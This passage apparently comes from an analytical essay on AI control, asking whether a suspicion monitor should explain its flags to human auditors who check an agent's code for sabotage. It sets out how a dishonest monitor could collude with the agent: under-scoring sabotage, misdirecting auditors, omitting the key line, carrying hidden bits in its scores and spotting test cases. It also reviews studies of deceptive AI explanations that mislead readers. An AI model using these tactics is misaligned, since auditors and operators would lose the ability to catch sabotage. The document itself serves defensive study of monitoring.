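| Arguments for and against (Sekwenz and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, the alternatives | Better than one suggestion if the AI is wrong | Slower than one suggestion |
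| Critiques of summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Yes, in the text | Yes, in passages they had skipped | More flaws found | About the same |
| Comments on code (McAleese and colleagues) | Yes, in the code | Often | More thorough reviews, more false problems | No comparison |

The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Being able to check the help is not enough. The fraud analysts could confirm a listed fact, but they already had it, and confirming it did not show whether the purchase was fraudulent.

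How much an explanation of the login edit would help the auditor depends on how well she knows the login system. She can see the forty changed lines, but if she doesn't know the system, she may not realise that line 212 matters or that the server normally rejects tokens with no expiry date. An explanation could tell her both, and she could confirm them by reading the code. A colleague who built the system would learn almost nothing from it.

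When the ranking is good, the time that explanations take matters less than one might infer from the fraud studies. Suppose explanations slow the auditors by about the same proportion as they slowed the fraud analysts, so that the auditors open only the top 80 actions each day instead of the top 100. If each group of ten near the bottom of the top 100 contains a sabotaged action one day in five, the auditors skip 0.4 sabotaged actions a day on average and still open 5.6. They would need to recognise 75% of those, up from 70%, to catch as many as before.

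If the six sabotaged actions were instead spread evenly over the 100 places, the top 80 would contain only 4.8 of them, and the auditors would have to recognise 87.5% to make up for the lost time. An operator can therefore spend more time on each audit when the monitor ranks actions better. The retailer's analysts did not face this trade-off, because they had to decide every purchase the software sent them.

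## When do explanations mislead their readers?

An auditor who reads a convincing case against an action may catch more sabotage only because she is more willing to call actions sabotage. If so, she will also accuse more harmless actions. To distinguish this from better judgement, an operator needs both her hit rate, the share of sabotaged actions that she calls sabotage, and her false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that she calls sabotage.

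### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, combines these rates into separate measures of judgement and suspicion. It assumes that every action gives the auditor a weak or strong impression of guilt. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for harmless actions and another, with a higher average, for sabotaged ones. She says "guilty" when an impression is stronger than some cut-off.

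d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and it measures how well the auditor tells guilty actions from innocent ones. It is 0 if she is guessing. The second, c, is the position of her cut-off. It is 0 when she favors neither answer and negative when she tends to say "guilty".

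Suppose an auditor reviews the day's 100 highest-scoring actions, six of which are sabotaged. Without explanations, she correctly flags 80% of the sabotaged actions (her hit rate) and wrongly flags 20% of the others (her false alarm rate). The table shows two ways explanations might raise her hit rate to 90%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Sabotage caught (of 6) | Harmless actions accused (of 94) |
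|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| More suspicious | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 | 5.4 | 32.9 |
| More discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

In the second row, she catches more sabotage but is no better at telling it from honest work. Each extra catch comes with about 23 extra false accusations. If a catch prevents $10,000 of harm, the change is still worthwhile as long as a false accusation costs less than about $425. But the operator could have got the same result without explanations by telling its auditors to accuse more readily.

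In rough audit estimates based on Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, quotations alone raised readers' sensitivity (d′) from about 0.85 to 1.17. Quotations with reasoning and a verdict left d′ at about 0.95 and moved readers' response criterion (c) from −0.14 to −0.60.

### Plausible explanations make AI judges agree more

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 AI models using the same two quantities. The models judged 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Each answer appeared both alone and with an explanation of why it was supposedly correct. A judge reading such an explanation, like an auditor reading an argument that an action is sabotage, has to decide whether to agree with a claim that may be false.

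| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Change in c | – | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 |

The judges became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, which could be due to chance. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

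Cai and colleagues tried 41 techniques of deliberate persuasion, including threats, but they worked no better than a plain justification. An operator therefore can't protect its auditors just by keeping persuasive language out of the monitor's reports.

In a control condition, the judges read vacuous explanations, which looked like the others but contained nothing specific to the question. These moved c by +0.08, slightly towards rejection, so the mere presence of text does not explain the result. The contrast is clearest for wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them alone. Judges accepted 36–39% of these answers when given a plausible explanation and 10% when given a vacuous one.

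The averages hide large differences between judges. Open-weight models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Four of the six commercial models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 2 to 6 points more and GPT-5.6 Luna 6 to 11 points more. Most of the judges were also already poor at the task, and an unsure reader has more reason to rely on an explanation, so explanations might sway experienced auditors less.

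### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

People respond to explanations in a similar way. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true they thought news headlines were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and people could revise their ratings. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw a short reason for each, written by GPT-3.

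An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,199 participants because it also includes 610 people who rated trivia statements.

These average ratings follow from the published version's regression figures:

| AI's verdict | Headline | Belief with verdict only | Belief with verdict and explanation |
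|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | False | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| False | True | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | False | 1.68 | 1.61 |

When people saw wrong verdicts without explanations, they still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones (2.61 against 2.39). Adding explanations reversed this, and they believed the false ones more (2.64 against 2.36). Most of the increase in belief in false headlines came from the wrong verdict, which raised it by 0.71 points, while the explanation added another 0.25.

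The top two rows most closely resemble an audit queue, where every flag's explanation supports the same conclusion. When the AI called a headline true, an explanation raised belief in true headlines by 0.15 and in false ones by 0.25. People moved towards the AI's conclusion in both cases, much as the AI judges did.

Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. But part of the difference may arise because an honest verdict often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves little room for change.

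For trivia, wrong verdicts had an even larger effect on belief, but explanations made no clear difference. The trivia results deserve some caution because the earlier version mislabels an example. It counts the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely than others to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

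### Wrong answers from stronger models can be harder to catch

If explanations mainly make readers more agreeable, an operator needs a measure that does not reward agreement. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one that they call error verifiability, meaning how well a model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct. A reader first judges the answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

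- wrong answers that the reader missed
- wrong answers that the reader caught
- correct answers that the reader rejected
- correct answers that the reader accepted

The score averages the reader's accuracy across the four groups once the justification is available. A reader who accepts everything gets 0% in two groups and 100% in the other two, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

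Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the working helped. The working did help AI readers that had to answer immediately, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. They had much more to gain because they could not work out the problem themselves before answering.

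The rest of the study used three small AI models as readers because their judgements agreed moderately well with the students'. The table shows how often the models caught wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects when they could see the justifications.

| Model that wrote the answers | Its accuracy | Caught, if missed without the justification | Caught, if also caught without it |
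|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 made the fewest mistakes, but its mistakes were among the hardest to catch. When readers had spotted a wrong answer without the justification, they accepted it nearly three-quarters of the time after reading DeepSeek-V3's justification. Some of this effect comes from the method, because readers reasoned in writing when they saw only the answer but not when they saw the justification. The method was the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences between them.

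A stronger model's remaining mistakes also tend to be on harder questions, where any reader would struggle, and some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. The pattern has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama4-Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the best verifiability score of the seven models.

These models are well behind current ones, but the result raises a problem for an operator choosing a monitor. A more capable monitor would probably raise fewer mistaken flags, though auditors may find each mistake harder to recognise.

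Training a model to write answers that people prefer may make its explanations more misleading. After developers trained Tulu3.1-8B this way, AI readers caught fewer of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Among the wrong answers that readers had missed without the justification, the share they caught with it fell from 71.7% to 60.2%, then partly recovered in the last stage of training. An operator that rewarded its monitor for explanations that auditors liked might get a similar result.

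### How a bad explanation can spoil an audit

A monitor can give a convincing explanation for flagging a harmless action. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), by Thurner, Jost and colleagues, contains a real example from a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks. A language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information that the organisation had scheduled them. Everything in such an explanation could be accurate except its conclusion. Convincing explanations of this kind raise the number of false alarms. Judging by the worked example, a shift in c of the size that Cai and colleagues measured would add about 14 false accusations a day.

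An auditor can also dismiss a correct flag because the monitor gives a weak reason for it. For example, the monitor might flag the login edit but cite a harmless change instead of line 212. If the auditor had seen only the score, she might have kept looking.

Cai and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by pairing answers with explanations written for other questions. The judges' rejection rate for correct answers rose by 30.7 percentage points, and all 14 judges became more inclined to reject. If auditors reacted as strongly, and the monitor gave irrelevant reasons for two of the six sabotaged actions in the queue, the auditors would catch about 0.6 fewer sabotaged actions a day. Even a monitor's weak reasons would usually concern the right action, so the real loss is probably smaller.

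Vacuous explanations increased rejections of answers only slightly, which suggests that a vague reason does less harm than an irrelevant one. When a monitor can't identify what is wrong, it may be better for the flag to state that than to give a made-up reason.

Discounting weak reasons is often sensible, though. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when the stated reason did not support the verdict, which protected people from some false claims. The habit becomes harmful when the monitor's score is better than its explanations, because a bad reason is then only weak evidence that the flag is wrong.

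An explanation can also draw the auditor's attention to the wrong part of a sabotaged action. If the monitor writes three paragraphs about line 30, the auditor may spend her 24 minutes there and never reach the sabotage on line 212. A monitor could misdirect her by mistake, or on purpose if it were colluding with the agent. Misdirection lowers her hit rate without lowering her false alarm rate, so she gets worse at telling sabotaged actions from honest ones. If her hit rate fell from 80% to 65% and her false alarm rate stayed at 20%, her d′ would drop from 1.68 to 1.23.

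The nearest evidence comes from another test by Cai and colleagues, in which 12 AI judges assessed answers that named an object in a picture. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with one. The figure fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object the wrong answer named. The box accurately marked an object that was in the picture.

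An accurate evidence pointer can therefore mislead, at least when it comes with an argument. The researchers did not test the box without an argument, or whether a mark in one place makes a reader miss a separate problem elsewhere, which is the risk the auditor faces. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had some protection against that risk because they looked at each image before turning on the software's marks.

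### Can auditors check the reasons?

Auditors can check a monitor's claims against the agent's code, which seems to address much of the risk that an explanation will mislead them. The people in the headline experiment had only a headline and the AI's text, so they were easier to mislead.

But people can still make mistakes when they are able to check a claim. Cai and colleagues' judges always had the image. In one test, they assessed deliberately wrong answers to easy questions. When asked these questions directly, they answered correctly 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 77% when there was a persuasive one. Some judges accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered themselves.

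Cai and colleagues had ten judges answer the question themselves before treating the explanation's conclusion as settled, which raised rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with explanations alone. Telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a large gain for one judge to a slight loss for another.

Separate checks by another model seem more promising. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each factual claim in a justification and add a note wherever it found a mistake or could not verify the claim. For Llama3.1-8B's answers on academic subjects, AI readers with these notes caught 50.9% of the wrong answers they had missed without a justification, up from 29.3%. Rewriting the justifications as numbered steps, in plainer language or in a less certain tone did not reliably help, because it gave readers no new information.

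Checking an explanation's claims also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. If the explanation of line 212 is accurate but doesn't mention the old phone app that needs such tokens, the auditor can confirm every sentence and still mistake a harmless action for a malicious one.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often readers notice such gaps. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI model's moral judgement of it and the model's reasoning. In some cases, they had removed an important step from the reasoning, made it contradict itself or added an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered explanations, the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

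| Flaw in the explanation | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Readers missed about a third of the contradictions and invented details, even though they could have found both by checking, and about 60% of the omissions. The true difference may be smaller, because some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state or not counted a gap as a "factual or logical error". Still, Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

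A confident tone reduced the share of readers who reported errors to 40.5%, from 50.4% when the wording was hedged. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so a confident tone may have made readers less willing to report errors but not necessarily worse at finding them.

AI checkers had the same weakness, though it depended heavily on their instructions. Park and colleagues compared three prompts:

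| Instructions to the AI checker | Omissions caught | Sound explanations wrongly faulted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Look for listed types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Look for omissions in particular | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Listing the types of error made the checker much better at discriminating. When told to concentrate on omissions, it caught still more of them, but only because it became more suspicious, and its ability to discriminate (d′) fell. An auditor who looks for omissions in every explanation might also become more suspicious and less discriminating, since almost any explanation leaves something out.

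### What security analysts worry about

Security analysts already review long queues of alerts, most of them false. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres and have used language models. Asked to rate five risks of using these models, they rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. The researchers supplied the list, so the interviews are weaker evidence of which risks participants would have raised unprompted. The interviews also recorded participants' opinions rather than measuring their mistakes.

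Many participants wanted to see the model's reasoning and sources so that they could verify its conclusions. Others doubted that explanations would help, because a model can cite unreliable sources or give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Participants also said that people rely too much on AI when they are rushed, tired or inexperienced, or when they feel less responsible because an AI system shares the decision.

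Their main fear was missing a real attack, whereas the main risk from explained flags in the operator's queue is false accusations. The difference depends on whether the AI argues for guilt or innocence. Security teams may use a model to dismiss alerts as well as raise them, and a plausible case for innocence would lead an analyst to require more evidence before treating an alert as real. If the auditor in the worked example moved from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 65% and 10%, d′ would still be about 1.67, but c would rise to 0.45. She would accuse only 9.4 harmless actions, but would catch 3.9 sabotaged ones, down from 4.8.

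Most participants therefore wanted models to err on the side of raising alarms and leave the final check to people, which works only if people do the check. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One manager described how analysts could gradually stop checking a model that kept being right, skipping one review and then another until the model was making decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

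## Do explanations give a dishonest monitor more room to collude?

Analysts who stop checking an honest model will miss its mistakes. If the model is dishonest, they will also miss whatever it hides from them. An operator that fears collusion between the monitor and the agent might therefore prefer a monitor that reports only a number. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The monitor may be dishonest.
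2. An explanation can carry more information than a number.
3. A person or another AI system acts on the extra information.
4. Explanations therefore give a dishonest monitor more ways to do harm.

The argument applies mainly to untrusted monitors, especially copies of the agent. Operators have reason to take it seriously if they can't rule out that such a monitor is dishonest, even without evidence that it is. But the extra room to collude matters less if a dishonest monitor already has an easier way to do harm, and an explanation can also reveal that the monitor is dishonest.

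### How much information fits in a score?

Information theory measures messages in bits. A message that could be any of *n* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits, so a yes/no flag carries at most 1 bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits.

The information in English text is harder to measure because some letters are much easier to predict than others. Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* estimated it by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. In one passage of 129 letters, 69% of the first guesses were right. A letter that the reader can guess carries little information. Shannon used the number of guesses a reader needed when they knew the previous 100 letters to estimate that ordinary literary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter,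 or roughly one.

English words average 4.5 letters, so a 100-word explanation has about 550 characters, including spaces. At about one bit per character, it can carry about 550 bits, with a range of 330 to 715 under Shannon's limits. The table applies these figures to the hypothetical operator's 10,000 daily actions.

| Monitor's output | Most it can carry per report | Reports per day | Most it can carry per day |
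|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | 1 bit | 10,000 | 10,000 bits |
| Yes/no flag, with exactly 100 "yes" flags a day | 0.08 bits on average | 10,000 | About 800 bits |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 10,000 | About 67,000 bits |
| 100-word explanation of each audited action | 550 bits | 100 | About 55,000 bits |
| 100-word explanation of every action | 550 bits | 10,000 | About 5.5 million bits |

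One explanation can carry about 80 times as much hidden information as one score. But the monitor scores every action, while auditors need explanations for only 100 of them, so a day's scores can carry more in total than a day's explanations. Withholding explanations would therefore still leave the monitor plenty of room to pass hidden information through its scores. Limiting scores to ten levels would only halve the total they can carry, and it would give more actions the same score.

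These figures are all upper bounds on how much hidden information a monitor could send. A score that has to rank an action correctly can carry little else, and an explanation of the login edit has to discuss that edit to look honest. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a message could do.

### Who acts on the explanation?

If the reader is a human auditor, the amount of information hardly matters, because the monitor needs no secret code to persuade her. The words "scheduled backup" might be enough to make her dismiss a real data theft. A low score could also make her less careful, but it can't give her a specific innocent explanation to believe. The experiments with AI judges and news headlines suggest that this kind of persuasion is a real danger.

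Capacity matters more if another AI system reads the explanations. An operator might send them back to the agent when blocking an action, or pass them to a second monitor that reviews the first one's work. The first monitor could then use them to pass the other system information that human readers miss. Experiments have shown that language models can do this under some conditions.

The operator can reduce this risk by controlling where explanations go. If only human auditors receive them, the agent can't learn anything from them directly. Keeping explanations in a log until an investigation reduces the risk further, although the operator should be careful about using that log to train new models.

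Hiding the monitor's explanations from the agent doesn't stop the agent from communicating with the monitor. The monitor has to read the agent's code, and forty lines of code can easily hold more text than a 100-word explanation. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and both would rather let sabotage through, the monitor might not need a message, because it only has to recognise the sabotage and not report it.

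### A dishonest monitor can simply give a low score

The strongest objection to withholding explanations as a defence against collusion is that a dishonest monitor can collude through the score alone. If it recognises the back door on line 212, it can score the login edit 12 instead of 87. The edit then falls thousands of places down the list, where no auditor will open it or read any explanation attached to it.

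In the worked example, six of the day's ten sabotaged actions reach the auditors, who recognise 70% of them and so catch 4.2 a day. If a dishonest monitor ranked the actions honestly but wrote misleading explanations that cut recognition to 50%, the auditors would still catch three. If it instead gave all ten sabotaged actions low scores, auditors working down the list would catch none. Withholding explanations would prevent the loss of 1.2 catches a day in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

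The operator can check for under-scoring with test cases, which are known acts of sabotage planted among the agent's real work. One badly ranked test case is weak evidence of dishonesty, because even the honest monitor in this example misses four sabotaged actions in ten. Suppose a dishonest monitor deliberately lets one more in ten through, for a miss rate of 50%. The operator would need about 150 test cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest monitor.

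The operator would also need to know that 40% is the normal miss rate, perhaps by testing an unrelated monitor of similar ability. Otherwise, a dishonest monitor would look like a weak one. The test results are still useful even if every miss is an honest mistake, because a ranking that misses half of the planted sabotage leaves the operator exposed.

Test cases work only if the monitor can't distinguish them from real work. A monitor that recognised them could score the planted sabotage honestly and give low scores to the agent's own sabotage. Random audits avoid this problem, but they are slow. If the agent sabotaged ten actions a day and the monitor under-scored them all, ten random audits a day would catch one about every five months.

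The operator might notice sooner that the top 100 actions no longer included any sabotage. This would be a useful warning if the monitor had once been honest. If it had been dishonest from the start, the top 100 would look the same as if the agent had never sabotaged anything.

Better tests could make misleading explanations more attractive to a dishonest monitor, because a low score would be more likely to expose it. The monitor could instead give the login edit an honest 87 but say the problem is a harmless change on line 30. Checking only the scores would not reveal this. An operator that shows explanations to auditors should therefore also check whether the explanations identify the planted flaw.

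### Specific claims are easier to disprove

A suspicion score alone gives investigators little evidence of whether the monitor was dishonest. If someone later finds a back door on line 212, the monitor's low score of 12 could have been an honest misjudgement. But if the monitor wrote that line 212 only changes the wording of an error message, anyone who reads the line can show that the claim is false.

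The operator could use this by requiring a short reason for low scores as well as high ones. To shield the login edit, the monitor would then have to state something false or leave out the important line. A separate AI system could compare the stated reasons with the code for all 10,000 actions, which human auditors don't have time to do. The operator would also need to trust that system not to collude. A weaker model might be good enough, since checking what one line does is usually easier than finding sabotage in forty lines.

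Honest monitors also make false statements, so one error is little evidence of collusion. A series of errors that all favor the agent is stronger evidence. If an honest monitor's errors were equally likely to make an action look better or worse, the chance of ten in a row favoring the agent would be about one in 1,000. Real errors may not be evenly balanced, so the operator would have to compare the suspected monitor's errors with those of a monitor it trusts.

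A dishonest monitor could mislead without saying anything false by accurately describing the other 39 changed lines and never mentioning line 212. Specific claims therefore help most when the monitor has to answer a particular question, such as what line 212 does, and least when it can choose what to describe.

### How much can a biased adviser communicate?

Economists have studied both lying and leaving things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes. In cheap talk, the sender can lie freely because nobody can verify the message, while in verifiable disclosure the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

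A monitor's report mixes hard and soft information. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment or belief as an example of soft. By that standard, a quotation of line 212 is hard information, while a score of 87 and a guess that the line is a deliberate back door are soft.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a better-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

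In a simple version, the right level of concern about an action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The monitor does best when the auditor's concern is 10 points too low, and the auditor does best when it is right. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best result. If the auditor believed exact numbers, the monitor would subtract 10 from each one. She would learn to add 10 back, and the monitor would then subtract more.

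The most informative arrangement that gives the monitor no reason to misreport has only two messages, "below 70" and "70 or above". The auditor responds with a concern of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. When the right level is exactly 70, the monitor does best if her concern is 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. It therefore does better sending the low message when the right level is below 70 and the high message when it is above 70.

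The largest number of useful messages, *N*, depends on the monitor's bias in points:

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × bias < 100

A bias of 2 points allows five messages, and a bias of 25 points or more allows only one, from which the auditor learns nothing. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) also treats the loss of information as a function of the sender's bias. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, but the receiver learns nothing from the messages if their interests are directly opposed.

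This result holds for messages of any length. If the auditor can't check any of a 100-word argument, she can learn no more from it than from a choice between "below 70" and "70 or above". The monitor can't systematically fool her either, because she knows its bias and allows for it. Explanations would therefore give a dishonest monitor no extra power over an ideal reader.

In practice, nobody knows an AI monitor's bias, or even whether it has the kind of stable goals the theory assumes. The persuasion experiments also suggest that many readers don't discount a plausible argument enough. But auditors can check many of a monitor's claims against the code, which cheap talk doesn't allow.

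### Evidence that a monitor can withhold but not forge

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers sellers who can't lie because buyers can check every statement at no cost after the sale. In one example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers conclude that the box has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and got a better price. If the seller claims nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. So the seller's best choice is to disclose the real number.

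Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

An operator could make a monitor's evidence harder to forge by having a program copy each quotation from the record. Auditors could then treat an action as suspicious unless the monitor quoted enough to show it was harmless. The monitor would have to quote line 212 to clear the login edit, and omitting that line would look suspicious.

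This depends on detecting the omission. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An operator can't verify that about a monitor, because a monitor that overlooked line 212 could produce the same report as one that deliberately hid it. Milgrom suggests that later work could model a buyer who doesn't know how much data the salesman has, which would be closer to the operator's problem.

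Presuming guilt would also overwhelm the auditors, because most of the operator's 9,990 harmless actions have no simple proof of innocence. Grossman's buyers can be sceptical of every box without any extra work, but an auditor has to spend time on each action the operator suspects.

Limited space makes selective reporting easier. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable items. A dishonest monitor with room for three quotations from the login edit would choose the three most innocent lines. An ideal auditor would assume that the other 37 lines were no more innocent than any of those three, but a real auditor would have to read them, so the quotations would save her no time.

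Grossman also discusses claims that are too vague to verify, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The monitor's claim that an edit "looks like a deliberate back door" has the same problem. When buyers can't check quality directly, a seller in Grossman's model can offer a warranty against a failure they can observe, and buyers distrust a seller who offers only a partial warranty. A monitor has no obvious way to offer a warranty, because it has no money to compensate the operator for missed sabotage.

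### Auditors who collude with the people they audit

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole extended the theory of employment contracts to a principal who relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor might find incriminating evidence and accept a bribe from the agent to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the evidence than the agent would pay to suppress it. Here, the hypothetical operator is the principal and the monitor is the supervisor.

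The comparison doesn't hold for bribes. Tirole's supervisor has no loyalty to the agent and hides evidence only for payment, but a monitor that is a copy of the agent might hide sabotage for nothing because it has the same goals. The operator doesn't know what reward would outweigh those goals. Training a monitor to report sabotage may change its behaviour, but that is different from offering a known sum to an employee who wants money.

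Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, apply this approach to shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager. They find that the harshest possible punishment isn't always best, because a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer a larger bribe, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A similar problem may arise with AI even without bribes. If the operator permanently shuts down any agent it catches, a monitor that cares what happens to the agent has more reason to protect it.

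Collusion can also happen before the monitor has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreements to misrepresent what the supervisor found from agreements to stop looking. A monitor might recognise the back door and lie about it, or it might never examine line 212 closely enough to recognise it. In the second case, its explanation could be sincere and its stored reasoning would show no sign that it knew about the sabotage, but test cases would still reveal the low score.

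In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, Kessler (2004) finds that audit frequency doesn't matter if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can forge evidence, the principal benefits from more frequent audits as well as more accurate ones. Copying quotations automatically would prevent a monitor from falsifying them, though the monitor could still lie in its scores and arguments.

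Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best arrangement can include random external audits. The monitor resembles an internal auditor because it can check every action cheaply, and the human auditors resemble external ones.

Kofman and Lawarree define external auditors as incorruptible. A human auditor may be just as honest, but she can still be misled. If she starts each audit by reading the monitor's explanation, her verdict is no longer independent of the monitor. An operator that uses random audits to check for collusion should therefore have the auditor reach a verdict before she sees anything the monitor wrote about the action.

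The later paper *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who doesn't know whether the auditor is honest. Preventing collusion is costly because the principal has to reward honest auditors as well as dishonest ones for refusing bribes, but if the principal allows it, dishonest auditors weaken deterrence.

An operator faces a similar choice about explanations, since withholding them also deprives auditors of an honest monitor's help. Suppose an honest monitor's explanations would raise recognition from 70% to 75%, adding 0.3 catches a day, and a dishonest monitor's would lower it from 70% to 50%, losing 1.2. Showing explanations would then increase expected catches if the chance that the monitor is dishonest is below 20%.

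That calculation assumes that a dishonest monitor ranks sabotage honestly and misleads auditors through its explanations. If three out of four dishonest monitors instead gave all sabotage low scores, their explanations would make no difference, because auditors would never see the sabotaged actions. The average loss from showing a dishonest monitor's explanations would then fall to 0.3 catches a day, and showing explanations would be worthwhile up to a 50% chance that the monitor is dishonest.

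## When should a monitor be asked to explain itself, and how?

An operator that can't rule out a dishonest monitor can limit it to quotations, withhold its explanation until the auditor has reached a verdict, have a different model write the explanation, or keep the explanation in a log. These options differ in how much of auditors' time they take and how much influence they give a misleading monitor.

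### How much better do auditors have to get?

Without explanations, the five auditors do 100 audits a day and recognise 70% of the six sabotaged actions they open, for 4.2 catches. Suppose reading an explanation adds six minutes to each 24-minute audit, so that they get through only 80 actions, and the top 80 hold 5.5 sabotaged ones. To catch as many as before, they have to recognise 4.2 ÷ 5.5, or about 76%. Explanations pay for their time only if recognition rises above that. The general rule is:

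recognition needed = catches without the help ÷ sabotaged actions opened with it

The table applies this rule to other formats, assuming that auditors catch 0.25 fewer sabotaged actions for every ten places cut from the bottom of the list. The times are guesses, based where possible on studies of similar formats in other fields.

| What the auditor gets | Minutes per audit | Audits per day | Recognition needed |
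|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 24 | 100 | 70% |
| Score and evidence pointers | 26 | 92 | 72% |
| Explanation from the start | 30 | 80 | 76% |
| Explanation after her first verdict | 27–30 | 79–90 | 73–77% |
| Explanation on request, in a third of audits | 26 | 92 | 72% |
| Explanation by a second model | 30 | 80 | 76% |
| Case for and against | 35 | 69 | 80% |
| Explanation stored, not shown | 24 | 100 | 70% |

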